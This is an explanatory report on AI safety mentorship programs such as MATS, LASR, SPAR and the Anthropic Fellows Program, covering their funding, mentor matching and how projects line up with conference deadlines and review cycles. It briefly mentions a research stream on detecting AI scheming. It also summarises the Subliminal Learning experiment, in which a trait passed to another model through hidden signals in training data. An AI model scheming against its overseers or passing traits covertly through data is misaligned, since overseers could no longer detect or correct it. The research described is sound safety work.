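# Turning AI safety mentorship-program projects into conference papers

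## What are AI safety mentorship programs, and what counts as a conference paper?

AI safety mentorship programs are short research placements, usually three or four months long, in which newcomers work on a project with an experienced researcher. AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, either by pursuing goals that nobody intended or through human misuse. The newcomers are called fellows (or, in some programs, scholars, mentees or participants), and those who start and finish together form a cohort. Their mentors usually hold research jobs at AI companies, nonprofits, government institutes or universities. Many of the projects are meant to produce a paper. Most of that work is in machine learning, the branch of computing behind today's AI, where the most valued papers appear at a few large annual conferences.

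Organizers run these programs because they think the field has more urgent problems than people trained to work on them. MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security), a nonprofit with 631 alumni, says its purpose is to solve a "talent pipeline bottleneck", and it looks for people the traditional routes into research might miss. Research teams want to hire people who have already done research, but these newcomers find it hard to do any without supervision, computing power and paid time. LASR Labs, a program in London, offers its fellows "a published result and evidence that you can do research".

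MATS reports that 75% of alumni who finished before 2026 have stayed in AI safety, and LASR reports 90% for its earlier cohorts. Both programs pick people who already look likely to succeed, so neither figure shows how many would have found work in the field without the program.

A PhD also trains researchers, but it takes years and ends in a degree. A fellow with 12 weeks can't spend six months on an idea that fails, as a doctoral student can. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* compares applying to a stream (a research agenda led by one or more mentors) to applying to PhD supervisors. But MATS awards no degree, and although it has offices in Berkeley, it is not part of UC Berkeley. Most programs don't require applicants to have a degree either. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, requires no PhD, machine-learning experience or published papers from applicants to its Fellows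 Program.

Internships are closer in length, but an intern usually works on the employer's own systems, and much of the result stays inside the company. Anthropic's fellows mostly use outside tools, such as open-source models and public interfaces to commercial ones, and aim for a public result, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*. Like internships, the program also serves as a recruiting route, since more than 35% of past fellows went on to full-time safety jobs at Anthropic.

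Courses differ in another way, because the teacher already knows the answers to the exercises. ML4Good (2026), for example, runs eight-day residential bootcamps for people who want to enter AI safety. Mentorship programs also do some teaching. MATS holds workshops and seminars, and LASR spends its first week on how to judge research proposals. But participants spend most of their time working on an open research question.

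### The main designs

MATS, Anthropic and LASR all expect full-time work. SPAR is remote and part-time, which lets students and people with jobs take part. AI Safety Camp is also online, and its fellows form teams around projects the organizers have already selected. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) recruits researchers, typically with a PhD or more, from fields that study complex and intelligent behavior. It pairs them with mentors from AI alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make systems pursue the goals their designers intend.

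| Program and round | Length | Weekly hours | Team size | Funding | Stated output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, Winter 2027 | 12 weeks | 40 | Individual projects, with some collaboration inside a stream | $19,200 stipend, housing, travel and weekday meals; compute up to $16,000 a month | Research plan midway, symposium talk at the end |
| Anthropic Fellows Program, January 2027 | 4 months | 40 | Fellows with Anthropic mentors | $3,850 a week in the US; compute about $15,000 a month | A public output, such as a paper |
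| LASR Labs, Winter 2027 | 13 weeks | Full-time | 3–4 | £15,000, food, office and flights | One paper per team |
| SPAR, Spring 2026 | 3 months | Typically 5–20 | A mentor with one or more fellows | No stipend under the 2025 terms; compute for some projects | Poster or talk at an online Demo Day |
| AI Safety Camp, 11th edition, 2026 | 3 months | 10 | Varies widely: one 2025 team had 3 members, another 23 | Planned stipends of $1,000 per member, only where it would help | Depends on the project |
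| PIBBSS, 2024 | 3 months | Residency in London, with one fellow part-time | Individual projects | Office and meals | Symposium talk |

"Compute" here means money for renting processors and paying for access to models, which can cost more than supporting the fellow when experiments use large models. MATS gives non-technical streams a smaller compute budget, up to $8,000 a month. It also changes its terms between cohorts. The Autumn 2026 cohort ran for 10 weeks and was the first in a new schedule of three cohorts a year. For Summer 2027, MATS advertises the same $19,200 stipend with $24,000 of compute. Anthropic's weekly stipend is more than twice MATS's $1,600, although MATS also houses its fellows. Not every Anthropic fellow works on safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* lists tracks in machine-learning performance and reinforcement learning as well as in safety and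 security.

The programs are similar in length but differ greatly in the hours worked. A MATS fellow who keeps to the schedule works 480 hours. A SPAR fellow at 5 to 20 hours a week works roughly 65 to 260, though SPAR allowed up to 40 hours a week in its Spring 2026 round. LASR concentrates effort the most. Three or four people working 40-hour weeks for the 12 weeks after the introductory one would spend 1,440 to 1,920 hours on a single paper, not counting the supervisor's time. LASR gives this as a reason to choose it, arguing that a full-time team can reach the rigor suited to an academic paper.

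Fellows get less supervision than the word "mentorship" may suggest. MATS tells them to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. Research managers partly make up for this by helping fellows plan their projects and get past obstacles. They are staff members who don't act as scientific supervisors, and at MATS they meet most fellows every week.

Only LASR requires a paper. MATS asks for a plan and a talk. SPAR's 2025 rules required a midterm and a final report and left the poster optional. AI Safety Camp has the loosest requirements. It calls itself primarily a "learning-by-doing training program", and its listed 2025 results fit that description (AI Safety Camp, 2025). One team studied how language models use punctuation and submitted a paper to AAAI, a general AI conference. Another made short videos about AI companies and handed out flyers in San Francisco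 for three months. At PIBBSS, one 2024 fellow got an extended abstract into a conference on multi-agent systems, while another spent the fellowship preparing to write journalism about AI safety. Counting only papers would leave out much of what these projects set out to do.

A program's whole cohort works for a fixed period called the main phase. Several programs then offer an extension phase of further supported research. MATS's extension lasts 6 or 12 months.

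### Preprints, workshop papers, conference papers and journals

LASR accepts a preprint, a workshop paper or a conference paper as its teams' final product. These receive very different amounts of outside checking.

A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly, usually on the website arXiv, without peer review by independent experts. Moderators screen it for basic suitability but do not check whether the findings are correct. Authors can post a preprint whenever it is ready, so it fits any program's schedule. Other researchers often read and cite it months before a conference decides whether to accept it.

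Workshops are one-day or two-day events that run alongside a conference, each on a narrower topic. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, describes them as "a less formal setting" for exchanging ideas. Each workshop that accepts papers has its own call for papers, and its review is usually lighter than the conference's. Most workshops publish no formal proceedings, so authors can generally submit a fuller version of the work to a main conference later. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals to hold a workshop, with acceptance rates between 21.5% and 25.4% in its three host cities. These rates don't measure how hard it is to get a paper into a workshop.

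A main-conference paper has passed the full peer review of the conference itself. The three conferences that matter most to these programs are NeurIPS, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Main-conference papers may come from several tracks. The NeurIPS 2025 poster sessions combined a main track, a track for datasets and benchmarks and a track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting results. Each track had its own chairs and criteria, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025).

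Institutions often add these kinds together. MCML (2026), a machine-learning center in Munich, announced 110 papers at NeurIPS 2026, with 94 at the main conference and 16 at workshops. LASR, by contrast, advertises papers at "NeurIPS, ICLR, and ICML workshops", which could mean workshops at all three conferences or only at ICML. Elsewhere in the same announcement, LASR specifically counts three main-conference papers at NeurIPS 2025.

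Journals are the remaining route. Two of the best known in the field, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, take submissions year-round.

### How a conference reviews a paper

The main conferences follow broadly the same steps, and the 2026 schedule that NeurIPS published shows how long each one takes.

Authors first register an abstract, a summary of about a paragraph, which helps the organizers find suitable reviewers. The full paper was due two days later, in early May. The conference then assigns reviewers, excluding those with a conflict of interest. Under NeurIPS rules, that covers family members, PhD advisers and their students, and anyone who has co-written original research with an author in the past three years. If a fellow's mentor publishes widely, the last rule can exclude many of the specialists who know the topic best.

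The authors saw their reviews 11 weeks after the full-paper deadline, and a week of discussion began five days later. During that week, authors answer criticisms, correct misunderstandings and sometimes report new experiments in an author response, or rebuttal. The reviewers then confer with the area chair for another week, without the authors. The area chair is a senior researcher who oversees the reviews of a group of papers.

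The area chair matters more than newcomers tend to expect. At ICML, the area chair weighs a submission against earlier work and recommends acceptance or rejection, so the outcome is not a simple average of scores. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) tells area chairs much the same and announces a trial in which some of them would summarize the reviews before authors reply. Authors would then have a better idea of which objections to focus on during their week to reply.

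Decisions came in late September, about six weeks after the discussion closed. Authors present accepted papers in December, most by standing beside a poster and talking to whoever stops. A few give a talk, known as an oral.

The process took 20 weeks from full paper to decision, longer than the main phase of any program in the table. A fellow who submits in the last week of a cohort will read the reviews about two and a half months after leaving, and somebody has to find time to answer them. Workshops decide much faster. For 2026, NeurIPS suggested that workshops take submissions until the end of August and required them to announce decisions a month later.

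### Acceptance rates, and why conferences outrank journals

About one submission in four gets into the main track of a leading conference. ICML (2026) accepted 6,552 of 24,661 submissions, or 26.6%. On the day of the NeurIPS 2025 decisions, the forum user root reported in *NeurIPS 2025 Decision Storm* that the main track had accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions, or 24.5%. NeurIPS has grown since. Sokolov and Kogan (2026), in *NeurIPS 2026*, count 7,896 main-track papers this year and 5,355 papers at ICLR. Their counts are best treated as approximate, because the article, written for the cloud company Nebius, gives an ICML total 200 papers lower than the conference's own.

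Other tracks can have much lower acceptance rates. NeurIPS accepted 40 papers to its first position-paper track in 2025 and reported a rate of about 8%. That rate counts only the 496 papers left after withdrawals and early rejections. Of the nearly 700 initial submissions, NeurIPS accepted less than 6%. An acceptance rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the track and which submissions the organizers counted.

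In most sciences, a conference talk is a step toward a journal article, which is the publication that counts. Computer science has long treated the conference paper as the main publication, and machine learning follows the same practice. One reason is speed. A conference sets its decision date in advance, while journal editors can ask for repeated revisions, and in a field where new models arrive every few months, a slow paper may describe systems that nobody uses any more. Another reason is that conferences draw large audiences. ICML had 20,456 people on site when it opened in Seoul in July 2026, after general registration sold out for the first time, and Sokolov and Kogan put attendance at NeurIPS this December at about 35,000.

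NeurIPS (2026) describes the papers in the leading journals as "rigorously reviewed", so stricter checking does not seem to be the explanation. It still invites some of these papers' authors to present at the conference, to give the work "increased visibility", and this year's program includes 88 journal papers alongside the thousands from the main track. For a fellow who needs a future employer to notice the work, that visibility is a large part of what a conference acceptance provides.

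## How are fellows, mentors and projects matched?

In some programs, the mentor sets the research question before anyone applies. In others, fellows spend a week or more of the main phase choosing one. Choosing a question often also means choosing a supervisor, because mentors mostly offer projects from their own research agendas.

### MATS: tracks, then streams

MATS chooses its mentors before its fellows. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues explain that the program trusts mentors to judge who can contribute to their projects. Advisers rate mentor applicants, and MATS uses those ratings to decide how many fellows each mentor gets. For returning mentors, it also considers ratings from research managers and past fellows.

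Newcomers first apply to one or more of seven tracks, broad areas such as theory, biosecurity and empirical research. MATS asks for written answers, two referees and a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants to the empirical track then take one or two further assessments, including a coding test of three to five hours. Those who advance choose and rank streams. Mentors then rank the applicants, often after their own interviews and work tests. MATS combines the two sets of rankings and sends each successful applicant a single offer.

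This process seems to give most people a stream they wanted. *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, an unsigned analysis on a website separate from MATS's own, covers the Summer 2026 cohort, which had about 2,200 applicants and about 120 offers. Of the 108 people who accepted, 37% joined their first choice and 61% joined one of their top three. Another 17% joined a stream they hadn't ranked, often because they hadn't submitted a ranking. Excluding them raises the two figures to 44% and 73%. Neither calculation includes people who turned down their offers, who may have liked their match less.

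An offer gives the fellow a mentor but often leaves the project open. Rocket and colleagues found that mentors most commonly "shaped" the choice, while some assigned a topic or presented a list. Approaches still vary. According to MATS, Redwood Research, a nonprofit, assigns projects by default but will listen to other ideas, one Google DeepMind mentor proposes about five projects to choose from, and a biosecurity mentor lets the fellow explore several in the first week. Another mentor, listed in MATS's *Summer 2026*, aims to settle the topic by week 2. Choosing a project can therefore take anywhere from almost none of the main phase to about two weeks of it.

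The effect of a failed first idea also depends on the stream. At the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies neural networks mathematically, most fellows work on several projects, so a single failure sets them back less. In one stream on detecting scheming, where an AI system secretly works against its overseers, every fellow works on part of the same project, so a dead end could affect the whole group. MATS asks for a research plan only halfway through the program, and a fellow who changes direction at that point has about six weeks left.

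Rocket and colleagues have some indirect evidence that changing direction may hurt fellows' publication records. The number of fellows who named their publication record as a career obstacle rose during the Summer 2023 program. It fell during the following winter's program, though more than 60% still named it at the end. They suggest that the winter fellows concentrated on publishable projects "instead of pivoting repeatedly". This fits what MATS staff remember, but it is based on career surveys, not on a record of which projects changed.

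Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who studies the internal workings of models, does much of his selection before the main phase. For Summer 2026, MATS (2025) announced a five-week online exploration phase for about 32 people, of whom about eight would continue to the 12-week program. Most participants would therefore work for five weeks without getting a place. In the Winter 2023-24 version, participants worked in pairs on a two-week research sprint, and Nanda chose fellows mainly on the results. The successful pairs kept their sprint projects, so they began the main phase with a question they had already tested.

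### The Anthropic stream: pitches and a trial week

The Anthropic stream within MATS runs its own matching process after fellows arrive. Candidates apply once to all of the stream's mentors, who often supervise projects together.

The main phase opens with a pitch session. In Summer 2026, when MATS called this group the "megastream", dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and other organizations presented projects they wanted to work on. Fellows can pitch projects too. Fellows then have about a week to try out the ideas and look for reasons they might fail before submitting their preferences. Assignments start in week 2. Whoever pitched the project becomes its primary mentor and makes the main decisions about its milestones, and other supervisors may join as co-mentors.

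Mentors supply most of the questions under this system, but fellows can test one before committing to it. The trial takes about one week of a 10-week main phase. A fellow whose idea fails during that week loses only a few days and can still choose another pitch. MATS doesn't describe a second round of pitches, so a fellow whose project fails in week 5 would presumably have to find a new direction with the same mentor.

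MATS tells applicants that fellows in this stream often get funding and mentorship after the program to finish their projects, "usually leading to a (co-)first author paper". A mentor who expects that extra time can pitch a project too large to finish in the main phase.

### SPAR: the mentor's project comes first

At SPAR, mentors write the research question before any fellow joins. SPAR asks them for a project that part-time fellows can complete in three months. The proposal must also explain how the work would help prevent catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Senior graduate students, academics and lab employees may propose anything within SPAR's focus areas, but junior graduate students have to stay close to their existing research.

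SPAR then publishes the accepted projects, and fellows apply to the ones they like. SPAR announced more than 130 projects for Spring 2026. Each mentor writes the application questions and decides how many people to accept. A mentor who finds no suitable applicants can accept no one, and the project doesn't run.

Fellows spend none of the main phase choosing a question, but the topic is fixed long before research begins. According to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, mentor applications for Spring 2026 were due on December 5 and research began on February 16. That left a gap of more than ten weeks in which another group could answer the question.

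If the idea fails, the fellow depends heavily on the mentor. SPAR requires regular written reports, which should reveal problems, but the mentor runs the project. A fellow working only five hours a week would also find it harder to start again than one working full-time.

### LASR: a week of evaluation, then teams

LASR Labs admits fellows before matching them to projects. Applicants take a skills assessment and an interview, and those who get in spend "week 0" studying a handful of candidate projects. They ask what each could achieve and whether it is worth three months of work. At the end of the week they state their preferences, and LASR Labs sorts them into teams for the remaining 12 weeks.

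LASR presents candidate projects, the fellows rank them, and LASR makes the final assignment. LASR doesn't say who thinks of the projects, but the supervisors probably supply many of them, since they have to supervise the work.

The LASR week and the Anthropic trial take about the same amount of time. Anthropic's fellows try projects out and can discover that an experiment won't work, while LASR's fellows mostly assess the reasoning behind a project and can discover that the answer wouldn't matter much. LASR justifies the time by saying that two equally well-executed projects "can differ enormously in how much they matter".

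A team that discovers a technical problem in week 4 has already used a third of its research and writing time. LASR's announcement doesn't describe a procedure for switching projects, and LASR still expects a paper from every team. The team will most likely narrow its question or report what went wrong. With three or four people, it can more easily test several alternatives at once.

### What mentors give, and what they want

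MATS advertises an hour a week of mentor time, and many streams offer about that much. In Winter 2023-24, fellows estimated that their mentors spent a median of two hours a week communicating with them and a mean of three, so a few mentors must have spent much more. These estimates may include written messages as well as meetings.

The terms that individual MATS mentors offer show how little an employer's type reveals about the hours:

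| Mentor's employer | Regular contact | Other help |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, an AI company | 30–60 minutes a week | Extra meetings on request, comments on drafts, a monthly career talk |
| Anthropic, an AI company | Weekly project meetings | Co-mentors and shared research infrastructure |
| ARC, a nonprofit | At least an hour a week, often 2–3 | A place in ARC's office and work with its other researchers |
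| An academic group that models pandemics | 30–60 minutes a week | Roughly weekly feedback from a postdoctoral researcher or PhD student |

Google DeepMind has several MATS mentors, but the table describes only one. Government researchers are harder to compare because LASR, which draws several supervisors from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives no weekly figure for any supervisor.

SPAR says its mentors have come from Redwood, Google DeepMind, RAND, Harvard and elsewhere, and that it expects 2 to 10 hours a week from them. For its Fall 2025 round, SPAR (2025) gave a range of 2 to 15 hours, depending partly on how many fellows the mentor took. On an older page, *For Mentors*, SPAR required only one hour a week. These hours cover the whole project, so a mentor who spends four hours a week on a project with four fellows may give each fellow no more individual attention than a MATS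 mentor does.

MATS sets its compute limits by whether a stream is technical, so a mentor at a rich company doesn't automatically bring a larger budget. SPAR projects can apply for up to $30,000 for research expenses. This money can determine whether a project is possible. A former MATS fellow writes in *The serious people are in War Mode* that the program budgeted $1,000 per fellow per week, and that a team of two requested $3,000 more. Before the program, the fellow had expected a salary to cover such experiments.

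Mentors also have their own reasons for taking part. In the survey by Rocket and colleagues, the benefits they mentioned most were helping new researchers, gaining experience as mentors, advancing AI safety in general and advancing their own projects. But far fewer mentors made progress on their own agendas than had expected to. Rocket and colleagues attribute this to first-time mentors expecting more than a 10-week program could deliver. In addition, 95% of mentors said that taking another fellow would have cut into work on their own projects.

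None of this measures how much mentors want a paper. One mentor in the survey expected at least one "top conference" paper from the projects, while another thought the research mattered less than learning to mentor. University mentors probably have the strongest reason to publish, because academic careers depend on papers. A company or government researcher might be just as happy with a test that colleagues can use. This is a guess based on how these careers work, and Rocket and colleagues don't break down the answers by employer. MATS designs the projects in its largest track to produce papers, sets of tests, software or technical reports, which allows for both preferences.

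### How fellows rate their mentors

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from Winter 2021-22 to Summer 2023. Among respondents, 72% said mentorship was the most valuable part of the program or a significant portion of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers.

The mentors who provided less value generally had very little time for their fellows or less mentoring experience. The best-rated mentors had more of both, including several safety researchers at the companies that build the largest models. Only 72 of those alumni (46%) answered the survey, and those who had a bad experience may have been less likely to reply.

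Comments from the Winter 2023-24 cohort describe a shortage of mentor time. One fellow's remote mentor met with them only once a week near the end, for 20 to 30 minutes, mostly to hear an update. The fellow did much of the project independently, with help from others. Another fellow's mentor knew the project only in outline, but the fellow got enough guidance from a research manager and other members of the cohort. Peers can evidently fill some of the gap, which may be one reason alumni value them so highly.

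Mentors also matter after the project. When MATS asked alumni in a 2025 survey how the program had helped them, the most common answer was better research or technical skills, with 32 mentions, but 21 people mentioned a reference from their mentor. A fellow may therefore have a career reason to choose a well-known mentor over one with more free time.

### What research managers do

MATS originally offered fellows optional coaching on planning, productivity and careers. The coaches rarely spoke to mentors, and two fellows with the same mentor might have different coaches, so it was hard to spot problems that fellows shared. In autumn 2023, MATS tried having a staff member meet each of mentor Ethan Perez's fellows every week to ask about progress, bottlenecks, computing needs and any feedback for Perez, then send him a weekly report. Perez said the reports provided "almost all of the value"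 of his own individual check-ins, and MATS adopted the model for most of the next cohort.

Research managers are valuable partly because fellows may hesitate to tell a mentor that a project is stuck, since the mentor's opinion affects who gets into the extension phase. It is easier to tell a research manager, who can help with the problem or raise it with the mentor.

In *What I like about MATS and Research Management*, a research manager says mentors meet fellows for 30 minutes a week by default, half the minimum MATS advertises, and discuss only the research. The manager handles everything else, including how to use the half hour well. In *About my Job*, another manager, who worked in London in 2025 and mostly with fellows in the extension phase, describes a weekly meeting of about 30 minutes and roughly an hour of follow-up per fellow, which includes commenting on plans and draft papers.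 The same manager warns that too much support and too little criticism early on can lead a fellow into uninformative experiments. MATS (2026) also lists help with conference submissions among research managers' services.

Fellows in the Winter 2023-24 cohort estimated that the support had given them a median of 10 extra productive hours over 10 weeks, and mentors estimated their own gain at four hours. These are personal estimates with no comparison group, so they are better evidence of satisfaction than of any effect on papers. Some mentors wanted more scientific help, and 40% of those who worked with a research manager suggested the manager could have more research experience.

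### Milestones

The first milestone for MATS fellows is a research plan. In Winter 2023-24, the plan had to describe a danger from AI (up to 20 points), explain how the fellow's work could reduce it (40) and set out a project with planned activities and outputs (40). MATS alumni graded the plans, and the median score was 76 out of 100.

The second milestone is the symposium at the end of the program. The Winter 2023-24 MATS fellows gave 10-minute talks over two days to their cohort and to researchers from the San Francisco Bay Area, and the audience graded the talks. MATS planned posters for the Summer 2026 symposium. SPAR's online Demo Day also draws researchers from AI safety organizations, and in one recent year SPAR awarded $7,000 in prizes there for the best posters and talks.

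These events give fellows a deadline and an audience before a conference does, but they also take time. One respondent to the 2024 alumni survey complained that writing a research proposal and preparing a five-minute talk "took quite a bit of time away from research". The respondent took part before MATS redesigned the research plan and introduced research managers. The newer plan still isn't a draft paper. MATS designed it partly to help fellows apply for grants, and many reused sections when applying for money to continue their projects.

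## Can a project of three or four months meet a conference deadline?

A team can often have a paper ready to submit by the end of a cohort, or within about a month afterward. Whether a conference has a deadline then depends on the program's dates, and the acceptance decision nearly always comes after the fellows have left.

### How far the hours go

At 40 hours a week with no days off, a MATS fellow in a 10-week cohort has about 400 hours, and an Anthropic fellow, who works full-time for four months (a little over 17 weeks), has about 690. A SPAR fellow has 65 to 260 hours, and a LASR team has 1,440 to 1,920. These totals overstate research time because they count every hour as research, while MATS, for example, expects fellows to attend most of its organized events.

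Anthropic originally planned six months of full-time work, or about 1,040 hours, for its first cohort of fellows, which was due to start in mid-March 2025. It wanted every fellow to finish as first or co-first author of a research paper. The current program lasts four months and aims only for a public output, which need not be a paper.

The table shows one plausible way to divide 400 hours for a fellow in the Anthropic stream at MATS, which includes a trial week. The other figures are illustrative guesses.

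| Activity | Hours | Full-time weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Trying out pitches and choosing a question | 40 | 1 |
| Research plan, final talk, seminars and meetings | 40 | 1 |
| Building and running experiments | 180 | 4.5 |
| Checking the results | 60 | 1.5 |
| Writing, figures and revisions | 80 | 2 |

Experiments get less than half of the total time. A fellow who drops an idea after two weeks of experiments has 100 hours left for experiments on the next one, unless they take time from checking or writing. Checking is tempting to cut because a draft with too few checks can still look finished.

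Sixty hours may be too little time to check a surprising result. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues describe a project from the Anthropic Fellows Program whose central experiment was simple. They instructed a language model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on those numbers, and the copy came to prefer owls too, although its training data never mentioned them. In the journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), the copy named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

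Much of the remaining work went into ruling out more ordinary explanations. The team trained control models on numbers from a model with no such instruction. They read the most frequent outputs by hand and had another model search for hidden references to the animals. They repeated the experiment with other animals and with trees. They also tried passing the preference between different model families, but the effect mostly disappeared. A fellow with a week and a half for checks could do some of this, but probably not all.

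A larger team can run such checks in parallel. A LASR team of three or four people has roughly four times the hours of a 10-week MATS fellow, but only two more weeks. Adding people doesn't shorten a training run that takes four days.

A SPAR fellow working five hours a week has fewer total hours than the table lists just for writing the paper. A SPAR paper therefore usually needs several fellows, longer hours, or a mentor who has already done part of the work. Four fellows working 10 hours a week would have 520 hours in total.

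### Where the deadlines fall

ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR each take main-conference papers once a year. In 2026, full papers were due on January 28 for ICML, May 6 for NeurIPS and September 25 for ICLR 2027. ICML lists January 22, 2027 as its next deadline, though it hasn't posted the full call for papers. Consecutive deadlines are 14 to 20 weeks apart, so a cohort of 10 to 13 weeks can easily start and end between two of them.

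Early or mid-May is a reasonable guess for the NeurIPS 2027 deadline, based on the past two years. The 2025 deadline was May 15.

The table lists five cohorts, each with the nearest deadline its fellows could realistically meet. MATS gave only the months for Summer 2026, not exact dates, so the gaps for that cohort are approximate. The other cohort dates come from MATS, SPAR and LASR Labs.

| Cohort | Main phase | Nearest usable deadline | Deadline relative to the end of the cohort | Decision relative to the end |
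|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR Spring 2026 | February 16 to May 16 | NeurIPS 2026, May 6 | 1.4 weeks before | 19 weeks after |
| MATS Summer 2026 | 12 weeks, June to late August | ICLR 2027, September 25 | About 4–5 weeks after | About 16 weeks after |
| LASR Summer 2026 | July 20 to October 16 | ICLR 2027, September 25 | 3 weeks before | 9 weeks after |
| MATS Autumn 2026 | September 28 to December 4 | ICML 2027, January 22 | 7 weeks after | 21 weeks after |
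| LASR Winter 2027 | January 11 to April 9 | NeurIPS 2027, probably early or mid-May | About 4–5 weeks after | About 23–24 weeks after |

MATS Summer 2026 and LASR Winter 2027 fit best, because their fellows can use the whole main phase for research and then have about a month to turn the results into a submission. However, LASR's stipend is meant to cover only the 13 weeks of the program, not that extra month. MATS should also fit next summer, when its cohort will run from June 1 to August 20, 2027. That would leave five weeks before a deadline in late September.

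SPAR Spring 2026 left less time before the deadline. The NeurIPS deadline came in the second-to-last week, when a fellow had worked between about 56 and 226 hours. A project near the top of that range, with several fellows and a well-prepared mentor, could have met the deadline, but one near the bottom would have needed a very small question.

The LASR Summer 2026 teams had a harder choice. ICLR's deadline fell nine weeks into their projects, so a team that submitted there gave up a quarter of its research and writing time. A team could instead wait for ICML's deadline, 14 weeks after the program ended. A team whose first experiments worked could reasonably try for ICLR, but one that changed direction in week 4 probably could not.

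ICLR's call for papers lists the deadline as September 25, but its author guidelines list September 16, which would have given a LASR team nine fewer days. The guidelines also forbid adding authors after the abstract deadline, about a week before the full paper is due, so someone who joins to help in the last few days can't become an author.

MATS Autumn 2026 fits the conference deadlines worst. It began three days after ICLR's deadline and ended seven weeks before ICML's, with the winter holidays in between. Seven weeks is enough to repeat an experiment or add a new one. Fellows who continue at MATS usually start again about two weeks after the main phase, which would leave them about five weeks. Everyone else has to fit the work around a new job, a degree or a job search.

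Some deadlines are out of reach for everyone in a cohort. ICML's 2026 deadline passed 19 days before SPAR Spring 2026 began, and its 2027 deadline falls at the end of LASR Winter 2027 teams' first week of project work. The timing should be better for Anthropic's next fellows, whose four-month program starts in January and ends in May, close to the NeurIPS deadline if NeurIPS keeps to its recent pattern.

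Workshops give fellows more chances to meet a deadline. ICML suggested April 24, 2026 as the submission date for its workshops and required them to announce decisions by May 15, one day before SPAR Spring 2026 ended. A SPAR fellow could have received a decision while in the program, but only by finishing a paper by week 10 of 13.

The equivalent NeurIPS date, August 29, fell at about the time the MATS Summer 2026 cohort ended, so fellows could send a short paper to a workshop and submit a fuller version to ICLR four weeks later. For LASR Summer 2026, the same date came after only five weeks of project work, which is too early for most teams.

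ICML has not yet listed a workshop deadline for 2027. AIScholar's *ICML 2026* gives July 10 as the first day of this year's workshops, 11 weeks after the suggested submission date. The same interval would put the next suggested submission date around May 20, 2027, about six weeks after LASR's winter cohort ends.

Preprints have no deadline, and many fellows seem to post theirs some weeks after the main phase. MATS lists five papers by its fellows on its research page dated between October 14 and October 19, 2026, including one on detecting AI training from a data center's power use. MATS doesn't give the cohorts or say where the papers were submitted. But the dates fall about three weeks after ICLR's deadline and seven or eight weeks after the summer cohort ended, which is roughly when fellows who kept writing through September would likely post.

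### Why decisions arrive after the cohort has gone

Even the faster conferences take about as long to decide on a paper as a whole program lasts. ICLR plans about 12 weeks from full-paper deadline to decision for its 2027 conference and ICML plans 14, compared with 20 at NeurIPS. To get an ICLR decision before the program ends, a LASR team would have to submit within a week of arriving, before it had chosen a project, and an Anthropic fellow would have to submit by about week 5.

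ICLR's new schedule helps a little. For the 2026 conference, papers were due on September 24, 2025, and ICLR announced decisions 17 weeks later, on January 22. The new schedule cuts that wait by five weeks, but the wait would have to be far shorter still for most fellows to get an answer before they leave.

Reviews come before the decision and create work for the authors. LASR Summer 2026 teams that submitted to ICLR could read their reviews on November 5, 20 days after the program ended, and had until November 18 to discuss them with the reviewers. MATS Summer 2026 fellows got their ICLR reviews about 10 weeks after their program ended. A SPAR fellow who submitted to NeurIPS waited almost as long. If a reviewer asks for another experiment, the authors may have to run it without the program's office or compute budget, unless they have extra months of support.

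A conference decision comes too late to help a fellow much with the next step. MATS normally starts its extension phase about two weeks after the main phase, well before any main conference could decide on a paper submitted near the end of the cohort. Employers who interview fellows that season will have to judge them on a preprint or draft and on what their mentors say about them.

### What a second or third attempt adds

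The main conferences reject roughly three in four papers, so many authors revise and resubmit. If a paper has a 30% chance of acceptance in each round and the rounds are independent, it has a 51% chance of getting in within two rounds (1 − 0.7²) and about a 66% chance within three (1 − 0.7³).

A 30% chance is slightly optimistic for an average paper. According to the Wikipedia article *International Conference on Machine Learning*, ICML's acceptance rate ranged from 21% in 2020 to 30% in 2024. At this year's rate of 26.6%, the same calculation gives a 46% chance of acceptance after two rounds and 60% after three.

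Three rounds also take a long time. A MATS Summer 2026 fellow who submitted to ICLR will hear on December 16. If the paper is rejected, it can go to ICML, which plans to announce decisions on May 3, 2027, and then to NeurIPS, which would probably decide in late September. By then the cohort will have been over for about 13 months. At the assumed 30% acceptance rate per round, about a third of the papers would still not have been accepted.

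The time for revision between rounds varies a great deal:

| Decision | Next full-paper deadline | Time to revise |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, September 18, 2025 | ICLR, September 24, 2025 | 6 days |
| ICLR, January 22, 2026 | ICML, January 28, 2026 | 6 days |
| ICML, April 30, 2026 | NeurIPS, May 6, 2026 | 6 days |
| NeurIPS, September 24, 2026 | ICLR, September 25, 2026 | 1 day |
| ICLR, December 16, 2026 | ICML, January 22, 2027 | 5 weeks |

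The NeurIPS 2025 decision date comes from ServiceNow Research's *Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), 2025*, and the ICML 2026 date from AIScholar. Six days is enough to correct mistakes and rewrite an introduction, but seldom enough for new experiments. Authors see their reviews weeks before the decision, so they can start revising early.

The one-day gap in September 2026 was worse than it looks because ICLR abstracts were due on September 18, six days before NeurIPS announced its decisions, and the major conferences generally don't allow a paper to be under full review at two of them at once. A team with poor NeurIPS reviews could withdraw and switch to ICLR, but waiting for the decision would most likely mean waiting for ICML in January. The five weeks between ICLR and ICML this winter are an unusually long gap, and a former fellow could use them to run an experiment that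 reviewers asked for.

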